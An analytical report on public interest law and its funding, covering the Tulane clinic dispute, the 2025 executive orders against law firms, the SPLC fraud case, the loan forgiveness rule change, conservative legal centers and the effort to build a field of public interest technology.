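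The plant's supporters then had more success by going to the Louisiana Supreme Court, which writes the student practice rule that lets law students appear in court. Business groups complained to the court, whose justices are elected, and it tightened the rule in 1998. Under the final 1999 version, students could represent a community group only if at least 51% of its members had low incomes, so a neighborhood association that wanted free help had to ask its members what they earned. Students also could not represent people whom the clinic had approached first, a restriction much like one that Congress had imposed on federally funded legal aid in 1996.

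The clinic's supporters sued and lost. In 2001 a federal appeals court reasoned that Louisiana did not have to let unlicensed students practice law at all, and that the rule left the clinic's licensed lawyers free to take any client. But the clinic had only a few licensed lawyers and relied on students for much of its work.

Shintech gave up on Convent in September 1998 and built a smaller plant elsewhere. The clinic survived. In 2010, the state's chemical industry backed a bill that would have stopped clinics at universities with state funding from suing government agencies, but it failed in committee. Tulane had protected the clinic from the governor and donors, but it had no say over the student practice rule.

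### How large firms came to do pro bono work

Unlike centers and clinics, commercial law firms have a great deal of money that doesn't come from donors. In 1989 the American Bar Association, with support from the Ford Foundation, started a project to get large firms to do more free work. Esther Lardent, who ran the project, challenged firms with more than fifty lawyers in 1993 to give 3% or 5% of their billable hours to pro bono work.

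These firms are so big that even a small percentage of their hours is a lot of legal work. WilmerHale had about 1,200 lawyers when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled on its case against the Trump administration. If each bills 1,800 hours a year, 3% comes to 64,800 hours, the equivalent of 36 full-time lawyers, compared with 13 at the average public interest law organization in 2004.

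The firms also had selfish reasons to take part. Pro bono cases give young lawyers courtroom experience that paying clients won't fund, and they help firms recruit students who don't want to work only for corporate clients. The trade press began ranking firms by their pro bono work, so a firm that did little could expect competitors to tell applicants about it.

Public interest organizations came to rely on help from law firms, especially in large cases against the government. A small center might supply the clients and the expertise, while a firm supplied a dozen associates to read documents. The arrangement was vulnerable because a firm has many other clients it could lose.

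### The 2025 orders against law firms

In the spring of 2025 President Trump signed a series of executive orders against law firms associated with his political opponents. The orders revoked lawyers' security clearances, kept them out of federal buildings and canceled government contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that they also required other companies with federal contracts to disclose whether they had hired the targeted firms. This requirement was probably the most dangerous part for the firms, because a defense contractor can easily find other lawyers.

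The orders accused the firms of discriminatory hiring and of "weaponising" the legal system against Trump and his allies, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump administration maintains 'chilling effect' with defence of executive orders*. The orders also objected to the firms' pro bono work.

Paul Weiss, one of the first firms to face an order, settled within a week. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the administration both supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight more firms made similar deals before Trump issued any order against them. In May 2025, Axios' *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (2025) put the total pledged at nearly $1 billion. At $1,000 an hour, $1 billion is a million hours, or about 550 lawyers working full-time for a year.

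Skadden's deal also affected its fellowships, which had been paying for graduates' first public interest jobs since the late 1980s. Under the terms Trump announced, the firm would fund at least five fellows a year for projects such as helping veterans and combating antisemitism. These are good causes, but the White House had previously had no say in what Skadden fellows worked on.

Four firms sued instead, and all four won.

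| Firm | A connection Trump objected to | Judge, and who appointed the judge | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign | Beryl Howell, Obama | May 2, 2025 |
| Jenner & Block | A prosecutor from Robert Mueller's Russia investigation | John Bates, George W. Bush | May 23, 2025 |
| WilmerHale | Mueller himself | Richard Leon, George W. Bush | May 27, 2025 |
| Susman Godfrey | The voting machine company Dominion | Loren AliKhan, Biden | June 27, 2025 |

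In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Howell wrote that no president had issued such an order before. Trump had put his motive in writing, which made it easy to prove. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Bates found that the order "makes no bones about why it chose its target" and that the reasons were the firm's clients, its causes and a lawyer it had once employed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) that, by June, every court that had considered one of these orders had permanently blocked all of it.

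The nine firms that settled had reason to fear that clients would leave long before a final ruling. The firms that sued were also afraid, and told the courts that the orders would be catastrophic for their businesses, according to the ABA Journal's *Appeals court shows some skepticism of Trump's effort to punish law firms*. But Perkins Coie won a temporary order against many of the sanctions the day after it sued, so firms that settled later knew that a judge might act quickly. They may still have thought that even if they won, the president would be angry and their clients nervous.

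### The appeals

The Justice Department appealed all four rulings. On March 2, 2026, it moved to drop the appeals, a decision WilmerHale called "clearly the right one," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. The department changed its mind the next day, and the court let the appeals continue. In its March 6 brief, the Department of Justice (2026) noted that the Susman Godfrey case alone had 353 government defendants, which suggests how many agencies the order covered.

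Two judges appointed by President Obama and one appointed by Trump heard the case on May 14. According to a report carried by the Miami Herald, the government's lawyer argued that the First Amendment does not protect a firm's commercial associations, including its choice of whom to hire. The government's better argument concerns security clearances, which courts have traditionally left to the president. The Trump appointee, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve that part of the dispute.

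Paul Clement, a Republican former solicitor general, argued for the firms. He said the executive branch normally decides questions of security through a careful 13-step analysis, which Trump had skipped in favor of a "blunderbuss" approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The firms' briefs also used the Paul Weiss settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026). That settlement is awkward for the government, because it is hard to see how a promise of free legal work would help if a firm's lawyers can't be trusted with secrets.

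The firms had support from across the political spectrum. Other law firms backed them in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026). Eighteen academics filed a brief comparing the orders with the methods of governments in failing democracies, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually argues for free markets and limited government, also supported the firms. It objected to the president punishing firms for their past clients and pro bono work, according to Morgan's *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument* (2026).

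Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks of the hearing, but none appears to have come by early December. The American Bar Association is suing separately over the campaign against the firms. In October it told a judge that Boris Epshteyn, a lawyer for Trump, was avoiding its subpoenas, according to Law360's *Trump Adviser Ducking Service In Exec Orders Suit, ABA Says*.

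### Did the orders work anyway?

The four firms kept their clearances and their access to federal buildings, but the orders may have deterred other firms from opposing the administration. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, cites reporting by the legal journalist David Lat that the biggest firms are mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. Masnick, who despises the settlements, says it is unclear whether the firms that settled did much of the free work they promised.

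In *What's it like inside those law firms?*, John Palfrey (2026) writes that pro bono help "has dried up for too many non-profits." Palfrey runs the MacArthur Foundation, a large funder of non-profits, so he is in a position to hear about it, but he gives no figures. Good figures may be hard to get. A firm can turn down an immigration case without saying why and do more work for veterans or small businesses instead, so total pro bono hours could stay the same even if help with suing the government disappeared.

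### The case against the Southern Poverty Law Center

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), founded in Alabama in 1971, became known for suing the Ku Klux Klan. In 1987 it won a $7 million verdict that bankrupted one of the largest Klan organizations. It also monitors groups it considers extremist, and many conservatives resent that it lists some of their organizations alongside the Klan.

In April 2026 the Justice Department charged the SPLC with defrauding its donors. The charges concern a program that paid informants inside extremist groups. ABC News' *Southern Poverty Law Centers pleads not guilty in federal fraud case* (2026) reports that an expanded indictment alleges $4.1 million in donations went to these informants. Prosecutors say that some of the informants first came to the SPLC for help leaving the groups, and that it offered them monthly payments instead. They also say that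 some of the money went toward recruiting new members and buying Klan robes and materials for cross burnings.

The SPLC pleaded not guilty on July 7. It says that the informants supplied critical intelligence, which it regularly passed on to law enforcement.

The government accuses the SPLC of misleading donors and banks about what it was doing with the money. Paying informants is not in itself fraud, and the police do it all the time. But someone who gave $50 to fight the Klan might be happy to have paid for inside information and still be furious that the money bought robes, so the government's case looks stronger if it can show that the SPLC knew about the robes.

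The SPLC also asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the prosecution was vindictive and part of a campaign against Trump's perceived enemies. It had already asked the judge to consider sanctions after prosecutors gave reporters an unsigned copy of the new indictment (CBS News, *Southern Poverty Law Center asks judge to weigh sanctions against DOJ*). On August 7 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Law360, *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*), and all 11 counts went forward (Knowles, 2026, *Federal judge rejects SPLC bid to dismiss DOJ criminal case*).

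*Court Rejects SPLC Motion To Dismiss Based On "Vindictive Prosecution"* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the court rejected the motion because the SPLC had not offered evidence of animus "on the part of the prosecutors involved in bringing this case." This is a much harder test than the law firms faced, because they could point to an order, signed by the president, that listed his grievances. An indictment lists only alleged crimes, so the defendant has to show what the prosecutors were thinking. The ruling doesn't mean that the SPLC is guilty, or that politics played no part in the decision to investigate it.

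On August 12 the government announced charges against Heidi Beirich, a former SPLC executive, according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts former SPLC executive in alleged fraud scheme*. Later that month she pleaded not guilty to conspiracy charges, according to Deese (2026), *Former SPLC chief financial officer pleads not guilty in donor fraud case*. The title "chief financial officer" is doubtful, since Law360's *Ex-SPLC Employee Charged In Feds' Informant Pay Case* calls her a former director who, prosecutors say, oversaw the payments to informants. The SPLC's trial was due to begin in October, and there appears to have been no verdict by early December.

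The charges cost the SPLC donations well before the trial date. By July, major charitable giving platforms, which pass money on to charities the donors choose, had suspended gifts to it. Rush, Marks and Schulkin (2026) argue in *If Federal Courts Don't Trust This DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?* that the platforms should hesitate to defer to a Justice Department that judges no longer trust. The platforms would look foolish if they kept sending money to a charity that turned out to have cheated its donors. But if they suspend every charity that the government indicts, prosecutors can cut off part of a charity's income without proving anything.

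The SPLC has hundreds of millions of dollars in reserve and can afford to wait for a verdict. A center like the one in Madison, which relied on one grant after another, might have closed before its trial began. Raising money from many sources, as Marian Wright Edelman did, also protects a group less if thousands of small donors all give through the same few platforms.

### Public Service Loan Forgiveness

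The government also has influence over individual public interest lawyers because many of them owe it money. Under Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which Congress created in 2007, the government cancels the remaining federal student debt of borrowers who make 120 monthly payments, ten years' worth, while working full-time for a government or a qualifying non-profit.

Suppose a lawyer leaves law school owing $160,000. On a plan that ties her payments to her income, she might pay $400 a month, or $48,000 over ten years, and the government would forgive the rest. If she leaves for a commercial firm after nine years, she has to repay the rest herself. This helps the program keep people in public interest jobs, but it also gives them a strong reason to care whether their employer qualifies.

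Until recently, any charity with the ordinary tax exemption counted as a qualifying employer for Public Service Loan Forgiveness. In March 2025 Trump ordered the Education Department to exclude organizations with a "substantial illegal purpose," and the department issued its rule that October, to take effect on July 1, 2026. The grounds for exclusion include helping people violate immigration law, supporting terrorism, illegal discrimination, some medical treatment of transgender children, and a pattern of breaking state laws such as those against trespassing or blocking highways. The education secretary decides whether to exclude an employer, and no court has to convict it first.

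The rule's listed grounds overlap heavily with subjects on which non-profits are suing the administration, and an official who thinks a legal aid group's immigration work is illegal could act on that opinion. Defenders of the rule say taxpayers shouldn't reward people for working at organizations that break the law, and few would disagree if the organizations had been convicted of something. More than twenty states sued over the rule in November 2025, as did a group of cities, unions and non-profits in a separate case.

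A lawyer whose employer loses its qualifying status keeps credit toward loan forgiveness for the payments she has already made. If this happens after seven years, she has made 84 payments, and the 36 she still needs will count only if she moves to an employer that qualifies. The organization would keep its tax exemption and its grants but could lose its most experienced staff.

The Education Department expected to exclude fewer than ten employers a year. Even so, a new graduate choosing between an immigrant rights group and a county prosecutor's office has to guess which will still qualify in ten years, and the prosecutor's office is the safer choice. The House Democrats' report lists difficulty hiring as one effect of the changes on non-profits.

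## How did conservatives build their own public interest law?

Some opponents tried to cut off public interest lawyers' funding, and others copied the lawyers' approach. The Pacific Legal Foundation, the first conservative public interest law center, opened in California in 1973. Its first president, Ronald Zumbrun, had worked on welfare reform for Governor Ronald Reagan. Reagan had already lost in court to federally funded lawyers.

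HistPhil's *History of Philanthropy and Conservatism* (2018) quotes Zumbrun's complaint that lawsuits had left government lawyers "hopelessly outmanned" and that business had failed to pool its resources against the suits. His start-up money came from J. Simon Fluor, who built oil refineries and pipelines. The California Chamber of Commerce also helped. It was alarmed that environmental groups had held up the Alaska pipeline, according to Heilbrunn's (2010) review of Steven Teles's history *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*.

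In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who was about to join the Supreme Court, had already urged the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to use the courts, saying the judiciary might be "the most important instrument for social, economic and political change." By 1978 the National Legal Center for the Public Interest, an umbrella group, had set up six more centers, in Atlanta, Chicago, Denver, Kansas City, Philadelphia and Washington.

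### What they copied and what they changed

*Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth 2005) draws on interviews with 72 lawyers for conservative and libertarian causes. The founder of one group told Southworth that it had decided "not to become an enemy of the public interest law movement" but to join it.

The new centers were non-profits like Ford's, with full-time lawyers and a tax exemption. They also took the market-failure argument that Ford's centers had used for consumers and the environment and applied it to taxpayers and small businesses. They needed the argument to qualify as charities, because the tax rules required a center to work on issues where the people affected had too little money at stake to hire their own lawyers. A small landowner might meet that test, but an oil company would not, so donations from large companies made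 people suspicious.

Unlike the liberal centers, the regional centers mostly filed "friend of the court" briefs and reacted to what liberal groups did. One founder wanted any regulator tempted to give in to environmentalists to realize that "whichever way I rule, I'm going to be sued."

| | Liberal centers, 1970s | Regional conservative centers, 1970s | Conservative groups from the late 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
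| Main donors | National foundations, especially Ford | Businesses and a few conservative foundations | Conservative foundations and other private donors |
| Usual role in court | Often a party to the case | Friend of the court | Many brought their own cases |
| Subjects | Often specialized | Regulation in general | Specialized, such as property rights or school vouchers |

Religious conservatives took up litigation later. Many evangelical Protestants distrusted politics and secular law, and their groups rarely filed lawsuits before the mid-1980s. These groups soon raised more money than the business-minded centers. In 2002 the American Center for Law and Justice, founded by the television preacher Pat Robertson, took in almost $16 million, more than twice as much as the Pacific Legal Foundation.

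### Were the early centers a failure?

The harshest early criticism came from a conservative. In the late 1970s the Scaife Foundation, one of the movement's main funders, paid for a study by the lawyer Michael Horowitz, who later worked in the Reagan administration. He called most of the centers' lawyers "appallingly mediocre" and complained that they had no ties to the leading law schools. He also thought the centers would achieve little as long as they were an "adjunct of a business community" that could afford its own lawyers. He wanted conservative foundations to stop funding most of the centers and hire law review editors and former judicial clerks instead.

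Some of the lawyers Southworth interviewed thought the founders had misunderstood their opponents. One said the founders believed Ralph Nader succeeded because he had an opinion about everything, when each of his organizations knew one subject thoroughly. Another thought it was insane to work from Sacramento while the Environmental Defense Fund was having lunch with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

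Teles gives a similar explanation. According to the Claremont Review of Books's summary, business dominated the regional centers, which resisted specializing and mainly wrote briefs in cases that interested their patrons. Teles also blames fundraising. If a center could afford either twenty briefs a year or one full lawsuit, the lawsuit would give it control over the client, the facts and the argument, but twenty briefs would look much better in a letter to donors. Corporate donors wanted help with their immediate problems, which often had little to do with defending free markets.

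He contrasts these centers with two later ones, the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), which chose their own causes and looked for suitable clients. The Institute for Justice represented homeowners in New London, Connecticut, whose city wanted to take their houses and give the land to a private developer. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling caused such outrage that many states passed laws limiting such takings.

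The Center for Individual Rights sued the University of Michigan over its use of race in admissions. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the undergraduate system but upheld the law school's. No corporation filed a brief on the center's side, while General Motors and 65 other large companies supported the university. A center that depended on large companies for income would probably have avoided the case.

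The Pacific Legal Foundation did not accept the claim that it had failed. In *The public interest*, a post on the foundation's website, Radford (2010) called the claim a "peculiar misconception" and said he looked forward to newer groups matching the foundation's record at the Supreme Court. Southworth's figures support Radford's view of his own organization. In 2002 the foundation had an income of about $7.3 million, a million more than the Institute for Justice, and it filed 34 Supreme Court briefs between 2000 and 2004. Even Horowitz had exempted it from many of his criticisms, though he still faulted it for being in the wrong city.

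Four of the six centers set up by the umbrella group were also still open in 2005, but their survival doesn't show that they had much influence in their first decade. Radford replied that his foundation runs entirely on charitable contributions, but he didn't say how much of that money came from businesses.

The early centers also trained some of the people who replaced them. The founders of the Institute for Justice had worked at the Mountain States Legal Foundation, the Denver center. The founders of the Center for Individual Rights had met at the Washington Legal Foundation, another 1970s group. Without the older centers, the newer ones might have had fewer experienced lawyers to start them and fewer mistakes to learn from.

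The conservative foundations had learned too, and in the 1980s they withdrew from many of the regional centers and began to coordinate their grants. Philanthropy Daily describes their method as "spread betting," in which they gave small grants to many people, knowing that most would fail. The heads of the main foundations stayed in their jobs for decades, so they could wait for results. Ford, by contrast, had dropped its three large environmental centers within about seven years. City Journal's *unfinished legal business* calls Horowitz's proposals a blueprint for the next wave of conservative centers.

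### The Federalist Society

Teles's most important finding, according to Somin's *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (2009), is that the law doesn't change just because voters or interest groups want it to. Somebody also has to supply trained advocates, organizations and judges, and conservatives got many of theirs from a student debating club.

Steven Calabresi and other law students started the Federalist Society at Yale in 1981. Two of his college friends, Lee Liberman and David McIntosh, set up a chapter at the University of Chicago, where Antonin Scalia, then a professor, advised them. The students felt outnumbered by liberal professors and wanted to hear conservative arguments. In 1982 the two chapters held a conference. The Olin Foundation helped pay for it, then funded a speakers bureau and helped students open chapters at other schools. Scalia and two other speakers from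 that first conference later became federal judges.

A Federalist Society chapter needs little more than a room and a speaker. The Society takes no positions on policy, and its debates include people who disagree with its members, which helped it win respect at liberal law schools. Through the Society, members meet each other, older lawyers and eventually people who are hiring. By 2005 it had about 5,000 student members at 145 law schools and 20,000 other members. Its income in 2002 was $4.1 million, less than a tenth of the American Civil Liberties Union's.

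The Reagan administration and the judges it appointed hired all of the Society's founders. Calabresi and Liberman both clerked for Scalia. Calabresi also advised Attorney General Edwin Meese, and Liberman helped screen candidates for judgeships under the first President Bush. Teles argues that this hiring changed the incentives for ambitious young lawyers, who had previously done better by keeping their opinions vague.

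A former official in the second Bush administration told Teles that membership was a "costly signal." Joining a conservative club at a liberal law school might annoy professors and future employers, so someone who joined anyway was probably sincere. Heilbrunn doubts that members risked much, noting that no one explains what consequences people faced for attending the annual barbecue of Ted Olson, a prominent member. The signal must also have weakened once everyone knew that membership led to good jobs, which may be why officials started checking who came to the monthly lunches.

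Members of the Federalist Society could go on helping each other for forty years, although the Society trained nobody to run a trial and paid for no lawsuits. A law school clinic teaches a student to handle a case but doesn't introduce her to the people who choose judges, and a litigation grant supports a few lawyers only until the money runs out. However, the Society's influence on government depended on Republicans winning elections.

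Debate and networking also left the conservative movement short of some kinds of lawyers. Teles found that it had plenty for famous cases but too few for the routine trial work that makes people obey a ruling. Clinics and legal aid offices are much better at producing lawyers for that work. Some religious conservatives tried to fix the shortage through the Alliance Defense Fund, which ran week-long courses for lawyers. In return, each lawyer promised 450 hours of free legal work over the next three years.

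Liberals later borrowed the Federalist Society's design for their own network, the American Constitution Society.

### Whose interest is the public interest?

Each side accused the other of misusing the term "public interest." Daniel Popeo, who founded the Washington Legal Foundation, complained that "the Ralph Naders and the Jane Fondas of this world" had been free to define the public interest for everyone else. Nader called the conservative centers "agents of corporations." A lawyer at a liberal center said the Pacific Legal Foundation was a public interest firm in the same way that ketchup was a vegetable under Reagan's school lunch rules.

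Radford claims that people invented the term "public interest law" around 1970 so that left-wing foundations could give tax-free money to activists. He is right that mostly liberals used it for a while. But of the 53 organizations that described themselves with the term in Supreme Court briefs between 2000 and 2004, Southworth counted 21 as conservative or libertarian.

Albiston describes a more serious objection from critics of all public interest litigation. They say there is no objective public interest, only what each group wants, and that lawsuits let groups that can't win elections get their way through unelected judges. They could add that the Ford and Olin foundations are unelected too. Defenders answer that lawsuits give a voice to people whom elected officials can safely ignore, such as welfare recipients or religious minorities, and keep a check on government.

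Albiston thinks the two sides' underlying disagreement is about democracy. A lawsuit that aims to change policy looks like cheating if citizens are supposed to choose representatives and then leave policy to them, but it is one way to participate if citizens are also supposed to take part between elections. She prefers the second view because voting does little for people with few allies and little money.

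The critics' argument is weak when Congress has given citizens the right to sue under a law, because a center that sues a polluter under that law is enforcing a policy that elected officials chose. The argument is stronger in constitutional cases, where a legislature can't simply overrule the judges. Conservatives used to make this argument often. One critic told *Barron's* in 1976 that the majority, through its elected officials, should have as much say about the environment as the Sierra Club. Since then conservative groups have asked courts to strike down campaign finance laws and economic regulations that elected officials had passed, although other conservatives still think judges should mostly defer to legislatures.

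Public interest lawyers don't need an agreed definition of the public interest if they claim only to represent people who would otherwise have no lawyer. That claim can be checked, since the homeowners in New London probably couldn't have paid for a case that went to the Supreme Court, while a pipeline company could. But far more people need a lawyer than the centers can help, and donors have a large say in who gets one. Having conservative donors as well as liberal ones brings in more points of view, but it doesn't help a worker whose problem interests neither group.

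### Industry money and allies in both parties

Horowitz wanted the conservative centers to succeed, so his charge that business money had corrupted them carries more weight than the same charge from liberals, who were bound to make it. He thought the money hurt the centers' credibility with the students and young lawyers they needed to recruit. We can't tell from his evidence how much harm the money did by itself, because the centers were also far from Washington and didn't specialize.

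The foundations that replaced the corporate donors also got their money from business. The Smith Richardson fortune came from cough medicine, and the Bradley Foundation grew rich when its parent company was sold. But an oil company may gain directly from a brief about drilling, while a foundation built on cough medicine has no stake in most lawsuits about property rights. The same distinction matters for money from AI companies.

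Once conservatives had their own centers, the two sides sometimes agreed. In 1990 the American Civil Liberties Union joined the Pacific Legal Foundation in challenging California's use of compulsory bar fees for political causes. In 2003 the Institute for Justice supported the men challenging a Texas law against gay sex, while more than a dozen conservative groups opposed them. Harvard Law School published a career guide to conservative and libertarian public interest law the same year.

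Conservatives therefore had their own reasons to defend the rules that all such groups rely on. This may help explain why the Washington Legal Foundation sided with the law firms that President Trump punished in 2025.

Legal aid gained much less from having conservatives in the field. Congress twice cut its budget while the conservative centers were multiplying. Albiston and Nielsen (2014), in *Funding the Cause*, found that conservative organizations got significantly less of their income from government grants than others did, so most had little to lose when those grants shrank. (One founder did tell Southworth that he had started his group with money from the Legal Services Corporation.)

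## Did the model work when it was copied for technologists?

Conservatives had already copied public interest law when, in 2016, the Ford Foundation and others began trying to copy it for technologists. They called the new field public interest technology, and hoped that computer science students could one day plan on a career in it, as law students can plan on one in legal aid. A public interest technologist might repair a website where people apply for benefits, help write internet standards, or explain to a civil rights group how a face recognition system works.

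Some people had done public interest technology work for decades. Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025), in *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, mention the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has defended rights online since 1990. In 2016 five foundations (Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Mozilla and Open Society) set up $18 million in grants for the field. The Ford Foundation says it has committed over $100 million since then. In real terms, that is less than the nearly $31 million it had spent on public interest law by 1976, because prices have risen at least sixfold since the early 1970s.

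### Freedman Consulting's comparison

Ford commissioned the memo *Here to There* from Freedman Consulting to learn from its own earlier success, according to the Ford Foundation's *Building a new field of Public Interest Technology*. Freedman was therefore assessing one of its client's proudest achievements, and assumed that the achievement was real.

Freedman Consulting found six parallels between public interest law and public interest technology. Both began at a time of public energy, which came from the civil rights movement in the 1960s and from growing curiosity about technology in the 2010s. Both suffered from market failure and uncertain funding. Both had work to do on many subjects, too few people from minorities, and plenty of young people looking for meaningful jobs. Apart from market failure, most of these parallels would also apply to nursing or teaching, so they are weak reasons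 to expect that what worked for lawyers would work for technologists.

The differences are more informative.

| | Lawyers | Technologists |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A law degree | No standard degree or test |
| Training | Law school, where funders can reach them | Many routes, some outside any school |
| Knowledge of government | Part of the job | Often very little |
| Government's knowledge of them | Agencies know what lawyers do | Many agencies don't know how to use them |
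| Link to social questions | Daily work involves justice | They can do the job without thinking about its effects |
| Moving between private and public jobs | An industry exists to help | Little help |
| Independent non-profits | Common | Very few, such as Code for America |

Lawyers also have a legal role that technologists lack, a difference that Freedman Consulting doesn't mention and that may matter more. In most courts only a licensed lawyer can represent a tenant, so a legal aid office has to hire lawyers, while a civil rights group can decide that it doesn't need a technologist. Lawyers can also force a response, because an agency that ignores a lawsuit will probably lose it. A technologist who finds that an agency's software is denying benefits to the wrong people can publish the finding, but the agency can ignore it unless a lawyer or a journalist takes it up. Paying to train more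 technologists doesn't make groups hire them or agencies respond to their findings.

The memo ends with five recommendations: plan carefully, find several sources of money, reach students during their education, work with large companies, and learn from other countries. The advice on education and funding fits the history well, but the advice on planning is more doubtful. Freedman Consulting gives much of the credit for public interest law to the three publications that Ford financed, but Ford was paying for the centers before work on the largest of them began.

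Freedman Consulting suggested that technology companies could lend their staff part-time, as law firms do with pro bono work, but conflicts of interest are a bigger problem in technology than in law. When a corporate law firm defends a tenant against eviction, its other clients usually don't care. But many of the questions that public interest technologists study concern the products of a few large companies, which also have the most engineers to lend.

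Freedman Consulting's memo explains how to start a field but offers very little on how to defend one against political attack. It covers such attacks in about one clause, which notes that later administrations "subverted" the mission of the federal legal services program. It then recommends government as one of several funding sources without discussing the conditions that came with government money. By 2018, Congress had restricted legal aid for more than twenty years, and Louisiana's governor and business groups had attacked Tulane's clinic in the 1990s.

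### Two numbers that don't hold up

Freedman Consulting contrasts about 92 public interest law centers in the 1970s with over 1,000 in 2000 to show how much the field grew. The later number comes from Nielsen and Albiston, who warn that their data can't measure the field's growth, so although the field surely grew, nobody can say it grew elevenfold. The number of American lawyers also roughly doubled between 1980 and 2000, from 542,205 to 1,066,328, so public interest law could have grown a good deal just by keeping pace with the profession.

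Freedman Consulting's other number, nearly 100 public interest law organizations before Ford's investment in the late 1960s and 1970s, is less reliable. It cites the same page of the same 1977 article for this number as for the 92 centers. That article, Graham (1977), reviews *Balancing the Scales of Justice*, a 1976 report by the Council for Public Interest Law. By 1976, Ford had been funding the environmental and general centers for about six years. Freedman Consulting almost certainly took a mid-1970s count, which included centers that Ford had helped create, and reused it as a count of what existed before Ford arrived.

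The claim also fits badly with other evidence. Halpern wrote in 1976 that the term "public interest law" had not existed five years earlier. Taken literally, the memo's two figures would mean that the number of centers hardly changed while Ford was spending most heavily on them, which would weaken the case for copying Ford.

This mistake makes the technologists' position look worse than it was. Freedman Consulting contrasts the supposed 100 early law organizations with the "dearth" of independent ones for technologists, and doubts that the independent model suits technologists. But before Ford got involved, the lawyers had legal aid offices and a small number of national groups like LDF and the American Civil Liberties Union. Technologists in 2016 had Code for America, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a few others. The two fields started from fairly similar positions, so the shortage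 of independent organizations in 2016 is a weaker reason to think they couldn't be built.

### The university network

The foundations put much of their effort into education. In 2019 Ford, the Hewlett Foundation and New America, a Washington think tank, formed the Public Interest Technology University Network with 21 colleges and universities. New America announced the first grants that year in *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology*. In November 2020 another 25 grants totaled nearly $4 million, according to New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost* (2020).

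The Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN) tripled its membership to 63 by 2023, but its main grant funding fell. New America's *The Public Interest Technology University Network* reports that the 2024 round awarded just under $1 million to ten projects, about a quarter of the 2020 total. The Network also runs smaller competitions, so its total spending is higher. One of its funders made a three-year, $1 million grant in September 2023, which ended this September (Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2023)). The Network is still active and scheduled a summit in Los Angeles for October 14, 2026, with investors among the speakers, according to PIT-UN's *Registration* (2026).

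CLEPR, which spread law school clinics, paid only for supervised work that earned academic credit and made each school take over the cost after two years. The technologists' funders were much less strict. Siegel Family Endowment (2023), one of the Network's donors, praised its structure for letting each college develop its own approach while drawing on the others' resources. This flexibility makes sense in a field with no agreed curriculum, but it makes membership hard to interpret. Members commit to developing courses, research and practical training, which could mean a new degree at one university and a few workshops at another.

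The Network also has far more schools to reach than CLEPR, which could reach nearly every future American lawyer through about 150 law schools. The United States has roughly 4,000 colleges, and the Network's 63 members are under 2% of them. Some good programmers also never went to college. Even if every member ran an excellent program, most technologists would never hear of it.

Training is only useful to the field if it leads to jobs. In October 2023 six members held career fairs that drew nearly 1,400 students and over 150 employers from non-profits, government and industry. The turnout is good evidence that students are interested, but it doesn't show how many got jobs, or whether those jobs were at non-profits or in industry. New America highlights the numbers of members, grant recipients and projects, but settling the question would require knowing how many graduates are doing public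 interest work five years later.

Some organizations pay for a technologist's first job, as the legal fellowships did for lawyers, but there are few of these jobs. Knodel and colleagues describe a fellow at Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, who worked on internet access for poor rural communities, and another at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London who opposed face recognition.

### The US Digital Service and 18F

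The best-known public jobs for technologists came out of the failure of HealthCare.gov, not the foundations' program. The government launched the site in October 2013 for people to buy health insurance, and it hardly worked. Engineers from technology companies helped fix it. The following year the Obama administration set up two permanent teams to give agencies this kind of help before a disaster.

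18F belonged to the General Services Administration, which handles the government's buildings and purchasing, and the US Digital Service belonged to the Executive Office of the President. Both hired people for a few years at a time, so an engineer could leave a company, work for the government and go back. The teams helped build Login.gov, which lets people use one account for many agencies, and Direct File, which let some taxpayers file their returns free.

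18F also tried to fund itself by charging other agencies for its work. Public interest law centers had similarly hoped that fee awards would free them from their donors, but neither source of income proved dependable. The General Services Administration's inspector general reported in 2016 that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch.

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order that renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service and made it the home of Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. The order described the purpose as "modernizing Federal technology and software," which was close to what the team already did. In February the administration dismissed about 40 of the team's staff. On February 25 another 21 resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services.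 Four days later the General Services Administration closed 18F, whose work it had classed as non-critical, and dismissed all its staff.

Musk's project also employed technologists, and its supporters thought it served the public by saving money. Both the old staff and the new claimed to be modernizing the government to benefit taxpayers. As with the conservative law centers, people's professional skills don't determine whose interests they serve.

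Congress passed a law creating the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, so a president who wants to close it has to persuade Congress. So far none has succeeded. The Obama administration created the digital teams without such a law, and Trump took over one and closed the other in less than six weeks. But a law doesn't guarantee that an office will survive. Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment, which Knodel and colleagues count as an early example of public interest technology, and stopped funding it in 1995.

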